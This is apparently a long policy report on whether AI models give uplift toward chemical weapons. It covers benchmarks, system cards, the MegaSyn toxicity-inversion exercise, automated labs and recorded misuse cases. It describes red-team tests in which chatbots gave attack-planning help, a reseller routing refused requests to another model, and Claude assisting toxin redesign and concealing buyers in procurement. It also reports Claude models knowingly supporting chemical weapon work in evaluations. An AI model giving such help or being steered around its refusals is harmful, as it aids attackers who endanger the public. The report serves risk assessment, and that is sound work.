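Most other chemistry results come from tests that models take alone. The most common is WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies wrote the benchmark and removed sensitive information before publishing it. The questions therefore test knowledge related to weapons but leave out the most dangerous knowledge.

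Amazon's models have gradually improved on this test. Nova Pro scored 63%, Nova Premier 66% and Nova 2.0 Lite 71%. The eight-point rise from Nova Pro to Nova 2.0 Lite is about 33 more correct answers. The newer model knows more of the relevant chemistry, but the scores don't measure whether a person could use the extra answers or could have found them with a search engine.

These scores also don't predict how the fields compared in the planning trial. Amazon's models scored higher on the biology part of the benchmark (82% to 84%) than on the chemistry part, but experts in Gupta and colleagues' trial rated the instruction much more highly in chemistry. The two results may come from different models, but they are a reason not to rank fields by benchmark scores.

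Reflection used WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice test, to assess the chemical risk of its open-weight model, Beam. It compared the probabilities Beam assigned to the four answers to each question, so a model that would refuse to write about the subject can still score highly. The test can therefore detect knowledge behind a refusal, which matters for an open-weight model because users can train the refusals away. Reflection acknowledges that higher accuracy alone doesn't show an operational capability. For biology, it also ran a trial with human participants.

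Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 18 models available by July 2025 on hazardous chemical knowledge and on how readily they refused to provide it. The laboratory sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones, with yellow requiring stronger safeguards and controlled release. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, but said a firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling. That is a sensible way to use a knowledge test. A low score can be reassuring, because a model that doesn't know the chemistry is unlikely to teach it, but a high score shows only that the more detailed assessment is worth doing.

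Some tests are less directly related to uplift. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* measured how well twelve open-weight models predicted the written structures of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic compounds. All twelve predicted the toxic ones better. The paper's description of this as a systemic vulnerability embedded in the models' knowledge goes well beyond the finding. Scientists may simply write more about toxic compounds, and predicting a compound's structure doesn't require knowing how to make or use it. The paper also counted as toxic any compound with the international "health hazard" label, which covers dangers such as cancer and organ damage. Acutely poisonous chemicals have a different symbol.

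Other tests check a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. Amazon's researchers showed models structural images of 105 chemicals, which experts had classed as dangerous, safe or contested. The model had to recognise the chemical, then answer a safe question correctly or decline a dangerous one. According to Krishna and colleagues, Nova 2.0 Lite handled dangerous questions more safely than Nova Premier, and its accuracy was between those of Nova Premier and Nova Pro. A model can score well by knowing a lot of chemistry and using it carefully, so a good score doesn't mean that its underlying capabilities are harmless.

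### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has some of the few results that separate chemistry from biology. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each field, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By 2025, the best models' biology scores were about 60% higher than the experts', and chemistry was "quickly catching up".

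The models' lead over experts is smaller in chemistry than in biology, perhaps partly because the chemists did better on their own questions than the biologists did on theirs. A model that scored 62% on both sets of questions would be 63% above the biology experts but only 29% above the chemistry experts. The relative scores therefore don't show that models know less chemistry than biology.

The institute also tested how well models and experts troubleshoot failed experiments. Experts averaged 38% in chemistry and 44% in biology. The institute reports that every frontier model it now tests beats the experts, and the best models score almost 90% higher than they do. The 90% figure probably describes biology, since it appears beside the 44% baseline. Even so, troubleshooting tests are more relevant to chemical risk than tests of factual knowledge, because Aum lacked help with failed attempts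 and the web provides that kind of help least well.

The remaining results are less useful for chemistry. In one of the AI Security Institute's studies, the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for those with only the internet. The institute says that in its internal studies novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not give the success rates or say whether any of the tasks were chemical. In its summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute cautions that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives.

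### System cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Many cards cover "chemical and biological" risks together, but most of the tests concern biology.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is one of the few to report a result for chemistry. Chemical defence experts used a version of the model without its usual safeguards and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Another gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The median score from the biology experts was 2.

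With so few ratings, the experts' disagreement is more informative than their average rating. They may have worked on different problems, used the model with different skill, or started with different knowledge, and a model can add little for someone who already knows the answer. There was no comparison group, so each expert had to imagine how they would have managed without the model. The ratings also don't measure how much the model would help a novice.

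The card describes other weaknesses that would probably affect novices more. The model made order-of-magnitude scaling errors, some of its yield and dose figures turned out to be guesses, and it was too optimistic about practical obstacles until challenged. Users who knew what to question often caught such mistakes, while others carried them forward. This fits the planning trial, where the instruction impressed experts but the novices' plans had a low estimated chance of success.

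Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The company calls this a conservative judgement and says it is hard to be fully confident that the model passes the threshold. All the automated tests behind the judgement are biological, so the judgement about chemical weapons rests largely on the handful of expert ratings. Later that month, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5 in the same category, saying it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Both classifications reflect how cautious Anthropic decided to be, not a measurement of chemical uplift.

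OpenAI's recent system cards also focus more on biology than chemistry. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical", all of them about biology. OpenAI did test the model on medicinal chemistry, but as a beneficial capability. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the tests used to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold come under a joint heading for both fields, but the headings for the tests themselves mention only biological capabilities.

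*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two exercises with the newest Claude models, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth metals. In the rare-earth exercise, 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. This suggests that the model saved considerable time on demanding technical work, but people who have just relied on a tool are poorly placed to judge how they would have done without it.

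Concentrating on biology is understandable, because a pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack, and a company with a limited budget may reasonably test for the worst outcome first. But a reader who sees "chemical and biological" in a heading could easily think that a developer has tested both equally. Developers may also focus their safeguards on biology. The AI Security Institute found it much easier to get past models' defences on harmful requests outside biology, though it did not give separate results for chemistry.

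### The missing baseline

Some critics say developers have become fairly good at comparing how much dangerous information different models give out, but have not established how useful that information is. Nobody knows how often an untrained person could complete a moderately difficult piece of chemical work with a textbook, with the web, or with a model. When testers get an alarming answer out of a model, sceptics reply that much of it is in an encyclopedia, and without those success rates neither side can show how much difference the answer would make.

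This objection applies to almost everything in the system cards and to all the knowledge tests. It applies less to the study by Gupta and colleagues, which used web-only groups as a baseline for planning. But that baseline covers only written plans, and in biology, large gains on written tasks did not lead to clear gains in the laboratory.

A chemistry version of Active Site's trial, with a harmless product as the target, could supply much of the missing evidence. Testing models of different strengths would show whether higher benchmark scores lead to more success in the lab. The tasks would need to use the same general skills as more dangerous work without teaching anything specific to it.

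Safety is the main difficulty. Even harmless products can require flammable or corrosive ingredients, and a university would hesitate to let untrained people work from a chatbot's instructions. Supervisors could step in before an accident, but that would correct the mistakes the trial was meant to observe. One solution is to count every safety intervention as a failed attempt. Teaching laboratories already let beginners do simple preparations under supervision, so the problem looks manageable for easy tasks, but less so for tasks hard enough to be informative.

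The trial would also have to be large. If 30% of novices succeeded with the web and 45% with a model (invented figures), the researchers would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The groups in Active Site's trial, which cost $1.9 million, were less than half that size.

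## Can AI lead to chemical threats that did not exist before?

The best-known evidence that AI could produce a new weapon comes from an exercise in 2021. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how scientific advances might affect the weapons treaties. It asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how someone could misuse AI drug discovery tools. The company's chief executive, Ekins, recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that its staff had spent years trying to avoid toxic effects and had never considered the question.

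Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, described the exercise in a 2022 paper with Ekins and two others. They steered MegaSyn, the company's program for proposing new drug molecules, towards toxicity instead of away from it. In less than six hours, it listed 40,000 candidates that met their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and many unfamiliar molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic than the publicly known agents.

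According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the result made Urbina and Ekins wonder whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and they decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. They kept details of the method out of the paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more.

### What the list showed

The exercise showed how easily specialists can turn a drug-design program towards harm. In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) attribute the hazard to how easily the program was changed and how many candidates it then produced, not to the toxicity of any particular molecule, because nobody made or tested one. It remains unknown whether a chemist could make each unfamiliar candidate, and whether it would be stable and as toxic as predicted.

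The known agents on the list are the best evidence that the predictions had some validity. Scientific American reports that the program proposed the nerve agent the researchers used as a reference, even though they had not entered its exact structure. The search can therefore find real poisons. But the researchers had steered it towards molecules of that kind, and a list of 40,000 would probably include some known members of a well-studied family anyway. The known agents are therefore weak evidence of what share of the other candidates would work.

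That share could be small. In *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who works on drug-design models writes that the models are good at finding relatives of known drugs but much worse at finding better ones. Predicting unusual strength generally requires a model to go beyond the data it learned from. The writer expects the list to contain very few agents much stronger than the best existing ones.

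The highest scores on such a list also tend to be too high, because ranking by score favors candidates whose toxicity the program overestimated. In a hypothetical case where prediction errors vary as much between candidates as true toxicity does, half of a top candidate's apparent lead over a typical one would, on average, be error.

Even if only one candidate in a thousand were usable (another invented figure), the list would contain about forty new poisons, which would be worrying. But nobody could tell from the list which forty they were, so someone picking candidates at random would have to make and test roughly a thousand molecules to find the first.

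### What AI-designed drugs suggest

Early replies to the paper compared poisons with medicines. Asimov Press's *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* pointed out that drug design runs into problems with stability, raw materials and manufacturing, which partly explains why AI had not produced miracle cures. The same problems would probably hold back new poisons. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) added that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible or affordable to make.

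This comparison was more reassuring in 2022 than it is now. Stańczak and Niazi report that molecules from AI-focused drug companies have passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, about 80% to 90% of the time, well above the historical average. They also consider the difficulty of making AI-designed molecules a weaker objection than it was, though developers still have to plan for it. AI can evidently help invent molecules that chemists can make and that behave roughly as intended in the human body.

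The same drugs have passed phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works, only about 40% of the time, in line with the historical average. This is less reassuring about poisons than it may seem, because many drugs fail in phase 2 when blocking a target in the body turns out not to help patients, whereas scientists already understand how the main types of chemical agent do harm.

These figures come from only about sixty molecules, and companies are more likely to disclose their successes than their failures. Each molecule in a trial was also backed by a company with chemists, laboratories and money. So the drug record suggests that a capable organisation could turn some AI predictions into real substances, but not that a person with only the predictions could.

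### Specialised and general-purpose models

MegaSyn is a specialised chemistry model that proposes and scores molecules, but it can't explain a procedure or answer a question about a failed experiment. The exercise also took place before ChatGPT existed. It therefore provides evidence about drug-design software but almost no evidence about general-purpose models. Alampara and colleagues nevertheless cite it to support their claim that general-purpose models can make dangerous chemical knowledge easier to reach.

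A general-purpose model could still matter if it helped people produce a substance from a list of predictions. It might do this by operating specialised tools for them, planning the laboratory work, or running the laboratory itself.

Researchers showed early versions of all this in 2023. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals, write code and control laboratory machines. It designed, planned and performed experiments, and improved the conditions for a widely used type of reaction. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), first released as a preprint in 2023, described ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools. ChemCrow planned and carried out syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts,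 and guided the discovery of a new compound.

ChemCrow's novel compound shows that such a system can contribute to new chemistry. But experts built and chose its tools, and they worked with it on harmless substances that they knew how to assess.

Connecting a language model to a specialised one makes the specialised model easier to use, but Campbell and colleagues note that machine learning in chemistry was already open to anyone with a computer and basic coding skills. The connection also doesn't improve the specialised model's predictions. If MegaSyn overrates a molecule, a chatbot that runs MegaSyn will repeat the mistake, perhaps with a persuasive explanation. More people could obtain a list of molecules like the one from 2021, but they would not have the chemicals themselves.

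A language model could add more by helping with planning. Alampara and colleagues found that general-purpose models on their own had limited success at working out how to make a molecule in several steps. The models sometimes proposed impossible structures or unsafe experiments when researchers used them to search for better molecules or conditions. In one comparison, however, GPT-4 was better at improving candidate molecules than two chemistry-trained models. The distinction between general-purpose and chemistry-trained models is therefore becoming less useful, particularly since GPT-4 is now several generations old.

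### Models in the laboratory in 2026

Automated laboratories could replace some of the physical skill that a language model cannot teach. A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. A cloud laboratory runs experiments that customers order over the internet.

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates recent progress. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and a language model sets up the search for good experimental conditions. A separate statistical program then chooses most of the experiments, and the language model is used again when something needs interpretation. In a five-day test, the system carried out 23 experiments and raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59%. It cost less and used much less starting material than a campaign directed by people.

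In a second test, on the surface properties of liquids, a measurement failed partway through, and the system found and corrected the fault. It finished just short of its target and correctly concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach that target. Aum's chemists lacked this kind of troubleshooting help when their plant broke down.

The system still depended on people in ways that matter for misuse. Specialists had built both laboratories, and in the five-day test a technician had to certify the physical set-up before the chemistry could begin. The system was also improving a process its users had chosen, which is easier than inventing a substance and testing whether it works.

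Möller and colleagues also describe a contest in which a language model and a team of experts each had 160 experiments to find a good catalyst. The experts spent 34.7 hours choosing their experiments, while the model took about one hour. But the experts tried a wider range of recipes, and their catalyst was more active on average than those from two separate runs of the model. The model also made reasoning errors that people found only when they inspected its work.

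In another experiment they cite, researchers replaced the real results that AI agents received with randomly shuffled ones, and the agents did about as well as before. The agents had evidently been choosing experiments based on what they learned in training, not on the results. A model that works this way should be weakest with substances nobody has written about, such as a new chemical weapon.

This weakness may not last. When the same researchers added a statistical step for choosing experiments, the agents used the results properly. Óptima divides the work in a similar way. The limits of a language model working alone are therefore a poor guide to what a well-designed system built around it can do.

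Such systems are still far from routine. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review from February 2026, describes most uses of language models in catalysis as proofs of concept, with narrow tasks, carefully selected tools and a lot of human oversight. A review from that date mostly covers models from 2025 or earlier, so it probably understates what the best current models could do with the same equipment.

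### The OPCW's scientific advice

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board set up a working group on AI, whose 15 members from science and industry met during 2025. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. The group identifies tacit knowledge, precursors and equipment as the historical barriers, and thinks AI planning tools can now lower some of the technical ones.

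The group found that most automated laboratories are still in advanced research settings but are becoming more modular, more commercial and easier to use remotely. It cites a count of 15 organisations that offer cloud laboratories. If laboratories come to rely less on human skill, the usual signs of a weapons programme could change, because governments have looked partly for specialists, equipment and purchases of chemicals.

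Cloud laboratories also introduce a new gatekeeper, the provider. All the physical work happens at the provider's site, so the provider can check its customers, record their orders and refuse suspicious ones. Whether these laboratories increase the overall risk will depend heavily on how well providers do this. Alampara and colleagues raise the possibility that hackers could take over an automated laboratory and bypass the customer checks, though a laboratory can only work with the materials it has.

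The working group's conclusions are careful expert judgements based on published research and 26 presentations. The group did not test whether anyone could do more with AI than without it. It also defined AI broadly, so it did not distinguish chatbots from toxicity predictors in many of its findings.

The group reads slightly too much into the 2021 exercise when it says the findings illustrate that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous chemicals. That may well be true, but Urbina and Ekins were specialists using software that their own company had designed. The exercise showed that the work was quick for experts, and nobody tested whether a beginner could do it.

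The group recommended that the OPCW keep monitoring AI, develop its own ability to assess automated laboratories, work with the companies that sell chemical planning tools, and agree with governments on signs of misuse. It also expects AI to help defenders. For example, a model can predict the reading an unfamiliar chemical would produce on an analytical instrument, which could help inspectors identify it even if no laboratory has a sample. A new agent might therefore be easier to detect than the known agents were when they were new.

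### Lists of named chemicals

In *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that AI weakens controls based on lists of named substances, because governments update the lists slowly while computational tools improve quickly. He thinks this makes nerve-agent attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable".

The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe wrote, "I'm not sure that anyone needs to deploy a new compound" to cause havoc (quoted in The Japan Times, 2022). Past attacks support his view, since Aum, Syria and Russia all used chemicals that had been known for decades.

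But Lowe's argument is about need, and states have sometimes wanted new agents they didn't strictly need. During the twentieth century, government laboratories kept developing nerve agents after they already had very lethal ones. Lowe's argument is therefore stronger for terrorists and criminals, who mostly want something that works, than for states.

Another reply is that making and testing a substance remain hard. The Japan Times column notes that software only supplies ideas, and that someone still has to make the molecules and test them to learn how harmful they are. Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. This is the most convincing reply about individuals and small groups. It will weaken if automated laboratories take over more of the work and become available without proper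 checks.

A legal reply is that a new compound would not give its maker a loophole, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is not limited to the chemicals it lists. This matters for states that care about appearing to comply, and for prosecutors after an attack. It is a weaker answer to Jogalekar, who is concerned with prevention. Suppliers and customs officers can't work out from a general ban which orders to question, so in practice they still depend partly on lists.

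### What states and novices could gain

A state laboratory has the most to gain from AI predictions because it can test them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory can make and assess fifty candidates a year. If one candidate in a thousand is usable, it would expect to find one in about twenty years. If better predictions raise the share to one in fifty, that would fall to about one year. The laboratory could also feed its results back into the model to improve later predictions. A novice who can't test any candidates gains nothing from either improvement.

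von Csefalvay argues that this possibility is old news. States and even well-funded groups have had the tools for computer-aided design of chemical agents for a long time, he says, and very little seems to have come of it. This is a good reason to doubt that software was what held states back. But the tools he was describing were those of 2022 and earlier, and a state would probably keep any success secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence.

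For an established weapons programme, AI would speed up work its scientists could already do. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher then at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating candidate molecules rapidly could speed the development of lethal weapons despite the practical obstacles. The resulting agent would be new, even though AI had only amplified an existing ability to create it.

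The gain could be larger for a country or organisation that has competent chemists but no experience of weapons work. Its chemists could make and test substances, and they would have more to learn from a capable AI adviser than those in an established programme would. No published study has tested this, and doing so responsibly would be hard.

A new compound would be a handicap for a novice. Language models are most helpful on subjects that people have written a lot about, and nobody has published instructions for a molecule that has never existed, or described what usually goes wrong. The novice would have to trust a prediction about its toxicity, then a plan that no chemist had tried, without being able to recognise a mistake in either. A novice would do better with a familiar chemical, so any help from AI would involve a danger that already exists.

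## What does recorded misuse show?

By early December 2026, no government, court or AI developer had publicly attributed a mass-casualty chemical attack to help from AI. Suspects in poisoning cases have consulted chatbots, and state-supported scientists have used one to redesign toxins, but no publicly known chemical attack clearly depended on AI.

Real cases have an advantage over trials because the people in them chose the task and had their own reasons to finish it, but the cases are much harder to interpret. It helps to ask of each one what the person wanted, whether the model supplied it, whether the same help was available elsewhere, and whether the help changed what happened. The last question is hardly ever easy to answer, though the first usually is.

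### What Anthropic found on its own service

The most detailed account from a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, none of which is chemical weapons: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities).

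Two of the five biological cases concern toxic chemicals, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers poisons that living things make. In one, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to build a catalogue of venom components and then a program to generate improved versions. The stated aim was new painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could have produced incapacitating agents. In the other, a researcher redesigned a range of toxins by computer for a national programme, also with largely medical aims. The researcher told Claude to keep the identity of some molecules vague in progress reports.

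Claude supplied most of what both researchers asked for. Anthropic had designed its biological filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the filter mostly didn't stop specialists working on new compounds. ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports Anthropic's statement that it blocked every malicious activity it identified. In these two cases, blocking meant closing the accounts in May 2026, after Claude had already helped.

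It is less clear what difference Claude made. Both researchers were working scientists, and protein-design software existed long before Claude could help design proteins. Anthropic describes only computer work in these cases and does not assert that either researcher intended harm, so neither case is an attack, or even clearly a weapons programme. These are still the closest recorded examples of AI contributing to a threat that is new to the world, and they involve skilled people with state support, who have the most to gain from new molecules.

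In one of the conventional-weapons cases, a procurement manager in Russia used Claude to help buy goods in breach of European trade controls, including by drafting enquiries that concealed the final customer. Anthropic found this activity particularly hard to detect because each request looked mundane. None of the goods Anthropic lists were chemical precursors, but the case is relevant to chemicals because precursor controls also depend on suppliers knowing who the buyer is. A model may therefore be able to help someone deceive a supplier of controlled chemicals.

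Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such misuse is. There is also little to compare them with. OpenAI's and Google's misuse reports are mostly about hacking, fraud and propaganda, and Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of its platform's possible misuse for biological weapons.

### Poisoning cases

The criminal cases involving toxic chemicals are on a much smaller scale. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, records one in Seoul. A woman allegedly asked ChatGPT whether a certain combination of substances could be fatal, then gave poisoned drinks to three men. Two died, and the third lost consciousness but survived.

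In North Carolina, a police affidavit alleged that a woman had used ChatGPT to research poisons and drugs that could kill or incapacitate. According to The Independent, which reported the case in October 2025, her husband gave evidence that someone had drugged him twice that summer. It was unclear which drugs were used, so it is not known whether she had asked ChatGPT about them.

Both suspects allegedly asked ChatGPT what certain substances do to people. The reported evidence consists of their questions, so it is unclear what ChatGPT told them. They could have found much of what they asked about elsewhere, since medicine leaflets and poison-control services warn the public about dangerous substances and combinations.

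Police in Seoul reportedly cited the suspect's chatbot queries, along with her search history, as evidence of intent. A question about whether something is lethal can help prove what a suspect knew or planned, even if the answer was useless or the suspect already knew it. A strong case against a defendant can therefore be very weak evidence about uplift from AI.

These poisonings matter to the wider question because, like most of the criminal cases in START's trial database, they involved individuals acting alone. If chatbots are making chemical crime slightly easier, the effect would probably appear first in crimes like these, not in mass-casualty terrorism. Nobody seems to have checked whether such poisonings have become more common or more often fatal since chatbots became widely used.

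### Explosives

Officials have confirmed chatbot use more often in bombings than in chemical attacks. Explosives do harm through blast and fragments rather than toxicity, and different laws control their materials, so the bombings are only indirect evidence about chemical weapons.

On 1 January 2025, a serving US Army special forces soldier shot himself and blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven other people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. ChatGPT probably made little difference, because he was a trained soldier and the information was available elsewhere.

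In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to a federal criminal complaint, records from an AI chat program showed that he had researched powerful explosions. The complaint also accused another man of shipping him a large quantity of material, which he would have needed no matter how good the chatbot's advice was. The complaint did not establish whether he could have built the bomb without the chatbot.

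A third case shows what was available without AI. According to the US Justice Department, the man who attacked New Orleans on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion had downloaded step-by-step videos from social media and built devices consistent with them. The devices did not detonate, so free, detailed instructions were not enough in this case. That weakens the claim that a chatbot adds much by repeating instructions, but it does not address whether a chatbot could have helped him find his mistake.

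Such cases are becoming fairly common. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In its most recent example, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 and allege that he used AI in what may have been planning for a school attack.

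An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI developers should give conventional attacks about as much importance as CBRN weapons. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent the most common misuse. Developers who focus on CBRN weapons can reply that a pandemic would do far more harm than a bomb, but this argument is weaker for chemical weapons.

### An armed group that uses AI

Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, is the best-documented example of an armed group using chatbots. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members and reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the group has made AI part of both combat and daily operations.

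Some recorded uses of AI went badly and show little sign of uplift. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes a faction that used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

Juelich found that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", though some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. This fits the argument in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists have generally preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology to sophisticated technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary.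 The evidence from Boko Haram so far supports both papers, although former members may know only part of what the group does, or may exaggerate it.

But a preference for simple weapons partly reflects how hard the alternatives are. Juelich warns, roughly, that if AI made a chemical weapon much easier to produce, a group that had once considered such weapons might return to the idea. Broekaret and Clarke, who reject both alarm and complacency, think that tools that ease planning and preparation are especially useful to decentralised movements and the individuals they inspire. Those individuals lack an organised group's colleagues and training, so they have more to gain from AI advice.

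### Tests that look like cases

News stories about AI and weapons often describe tests. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported that two Claude models had knowingly supported chemical weapon development "in small ways". This happened in Anthropic's own evaluations, and no real attacker was involved.

In November, Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The mass-casualty attack was a bombing. Earlier in the year, the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses, and DW reports that 32% of the requests produced usable information. ICCT describes this result differently, as a third of the models giving help.

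These tests are good evidence that safeguards often fail, so we should not assume that a model refused a real attacker. They are weaker evidence about danger, because a usable answer may be easy to find online and an investigator does not have to act on it. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) starts from another such test, in which chatbots gave biosecurity experts detailed suggestions, and considers how chatbots could help someone move faster from intent to a feasible toxin plot. This account is plausible, but the public cases do not yet include a clear example.

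### Use and uplift

As more people use chatbots, more criminals will use them too, even if the chatbots give them no advantage. Suppose there were twenty plots a year, and the share in which a plotter consulted a chatbot rose from 10% to 50%. The number of plots "involving AI" would rise from two to ten, even though the total number of plots, and perhaps the number that succeed, had not changed.

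Good evidence of uplift would be a record of someone who failed, got a specific correction from a model, and then succeeded, with no other likely source for the correction. The closest public example involves missiles. Anthropic found a group of engineers in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

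This confirms that people building real weapons use AI to troubleshoot, which is probably the kind of help that matters most in chemistry too. But Anthropic has no evidence that the group deployed a working weapon, and the group's members already had expertise and hardware. A similar case involving chemical weapons would be much more informative than another suspect's search history.

A failed attack doesn't prove that the model gave no uplift. Someone whose chance of success rises from 1% to 5% with a model's help will still usually fail. And if using a model discouraged someone from attempting an attack, there would be no attack to investigate.

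### Why so much is missing

Each developer sees only what happens on its own service, and in two cases Anthropic could see only part of what the users were doing with AI. In one, a biology case, a platform that resold access to AI models automatically used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Part of the platform's traffic went through a service that kept no records of the content. The operator returned within days of Anthropic closing the accounts. In the other case, a Chinese defence researcher ran a private model alongside Claude.

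*Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release. These models are also even harder to monitor. Someone who runs one on their own computer leaves no log with a provider, so the police would have to seize the computer to learn what they asked.

Plots that fail early often stay secret, and prosecutors do not have to publish a suspect's conversations with an AI model. Suppose each serious AI-assisted chemical plot had a 10% chance of becoming public (an invented figure). If there had been ten such plots, there would be a 35% chance that the public had heard of none of them (0.9^10).

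Other biases can make recorded misuse look worse than it is. Reporters may mention AI where it hardly mattered, because a chatbot is more newsworthy than a library book. Developers choose which cases to publish, and may publish more cases to look vigilant or fewer to avoid embarrassment. It is hard to tell whether these biases overstate or understate misuse overall.

A mass-casualty attack would be very hard to hide, though AI's part in it might not be obvious. The absence of any known AI-assisted case is therefore modest evidence against the more alarming forecasts. Even if AI had doubled the earlier illustrative rate of 0.4 attacks a year from the start of 2025, the chance of no AI-assisted attack by early December 2026 would still be about 46%.

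### Predictions that events can test

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work backwards to its likely causes. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and colleagues examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. They conclude with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack.

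Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, interviewed Casper about the work. He counted an act of terrorism as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. Two of the expectations he described apply to chemical attacks:

- The harm will come through one of the routes that developers and government institutes already watch, mainly biological, chemical and cyber.
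- The attacker will have used either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model, meaning one whose parameters the developer keeps private.

The first expectation would fail if AI-assisted terrorists crossed the threshold with an ordinary bomb, which seems at least as likely as a chemical attack, judging by the plots so far. But an analyst who counts only cyber, biological and chemical events would exclude the bombing, and the expectation could then hardly fail.

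The second would fail if the attacker had relied on a well-protected closed model. For the test to be fair, someone has to define "well-protected" before an attack, because afterward almost any safeguard the attacker got past will look poor. Investigators would also need to find out which model the attacker used, which could be difficult if it ran offline.

Both expectations are about how the first major event will happen, so a year without one neither confirms nor refutes them. Observers also need to agree on what "AI-enabled" means. If one chatbot query is enough, an attack could qualify even if the attacker would have done the same with a search engine. A stricter standard would require evidence that the model supplied something the attacker needed and could not readily have found elsewhere. Few public cases so far include such evidence.

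## Does the distinction change what should be done?

Developers and governments have to set rules while the evidence on chemical misuse is thin. Whether AI creates new risks or amplifies existing ones could affect whom they guard against and how they divide their effort between limiting models and controlling chemicals. Several developers already include a version of this distinction in their safety policies.

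### Known and novel weapons in developers' rules

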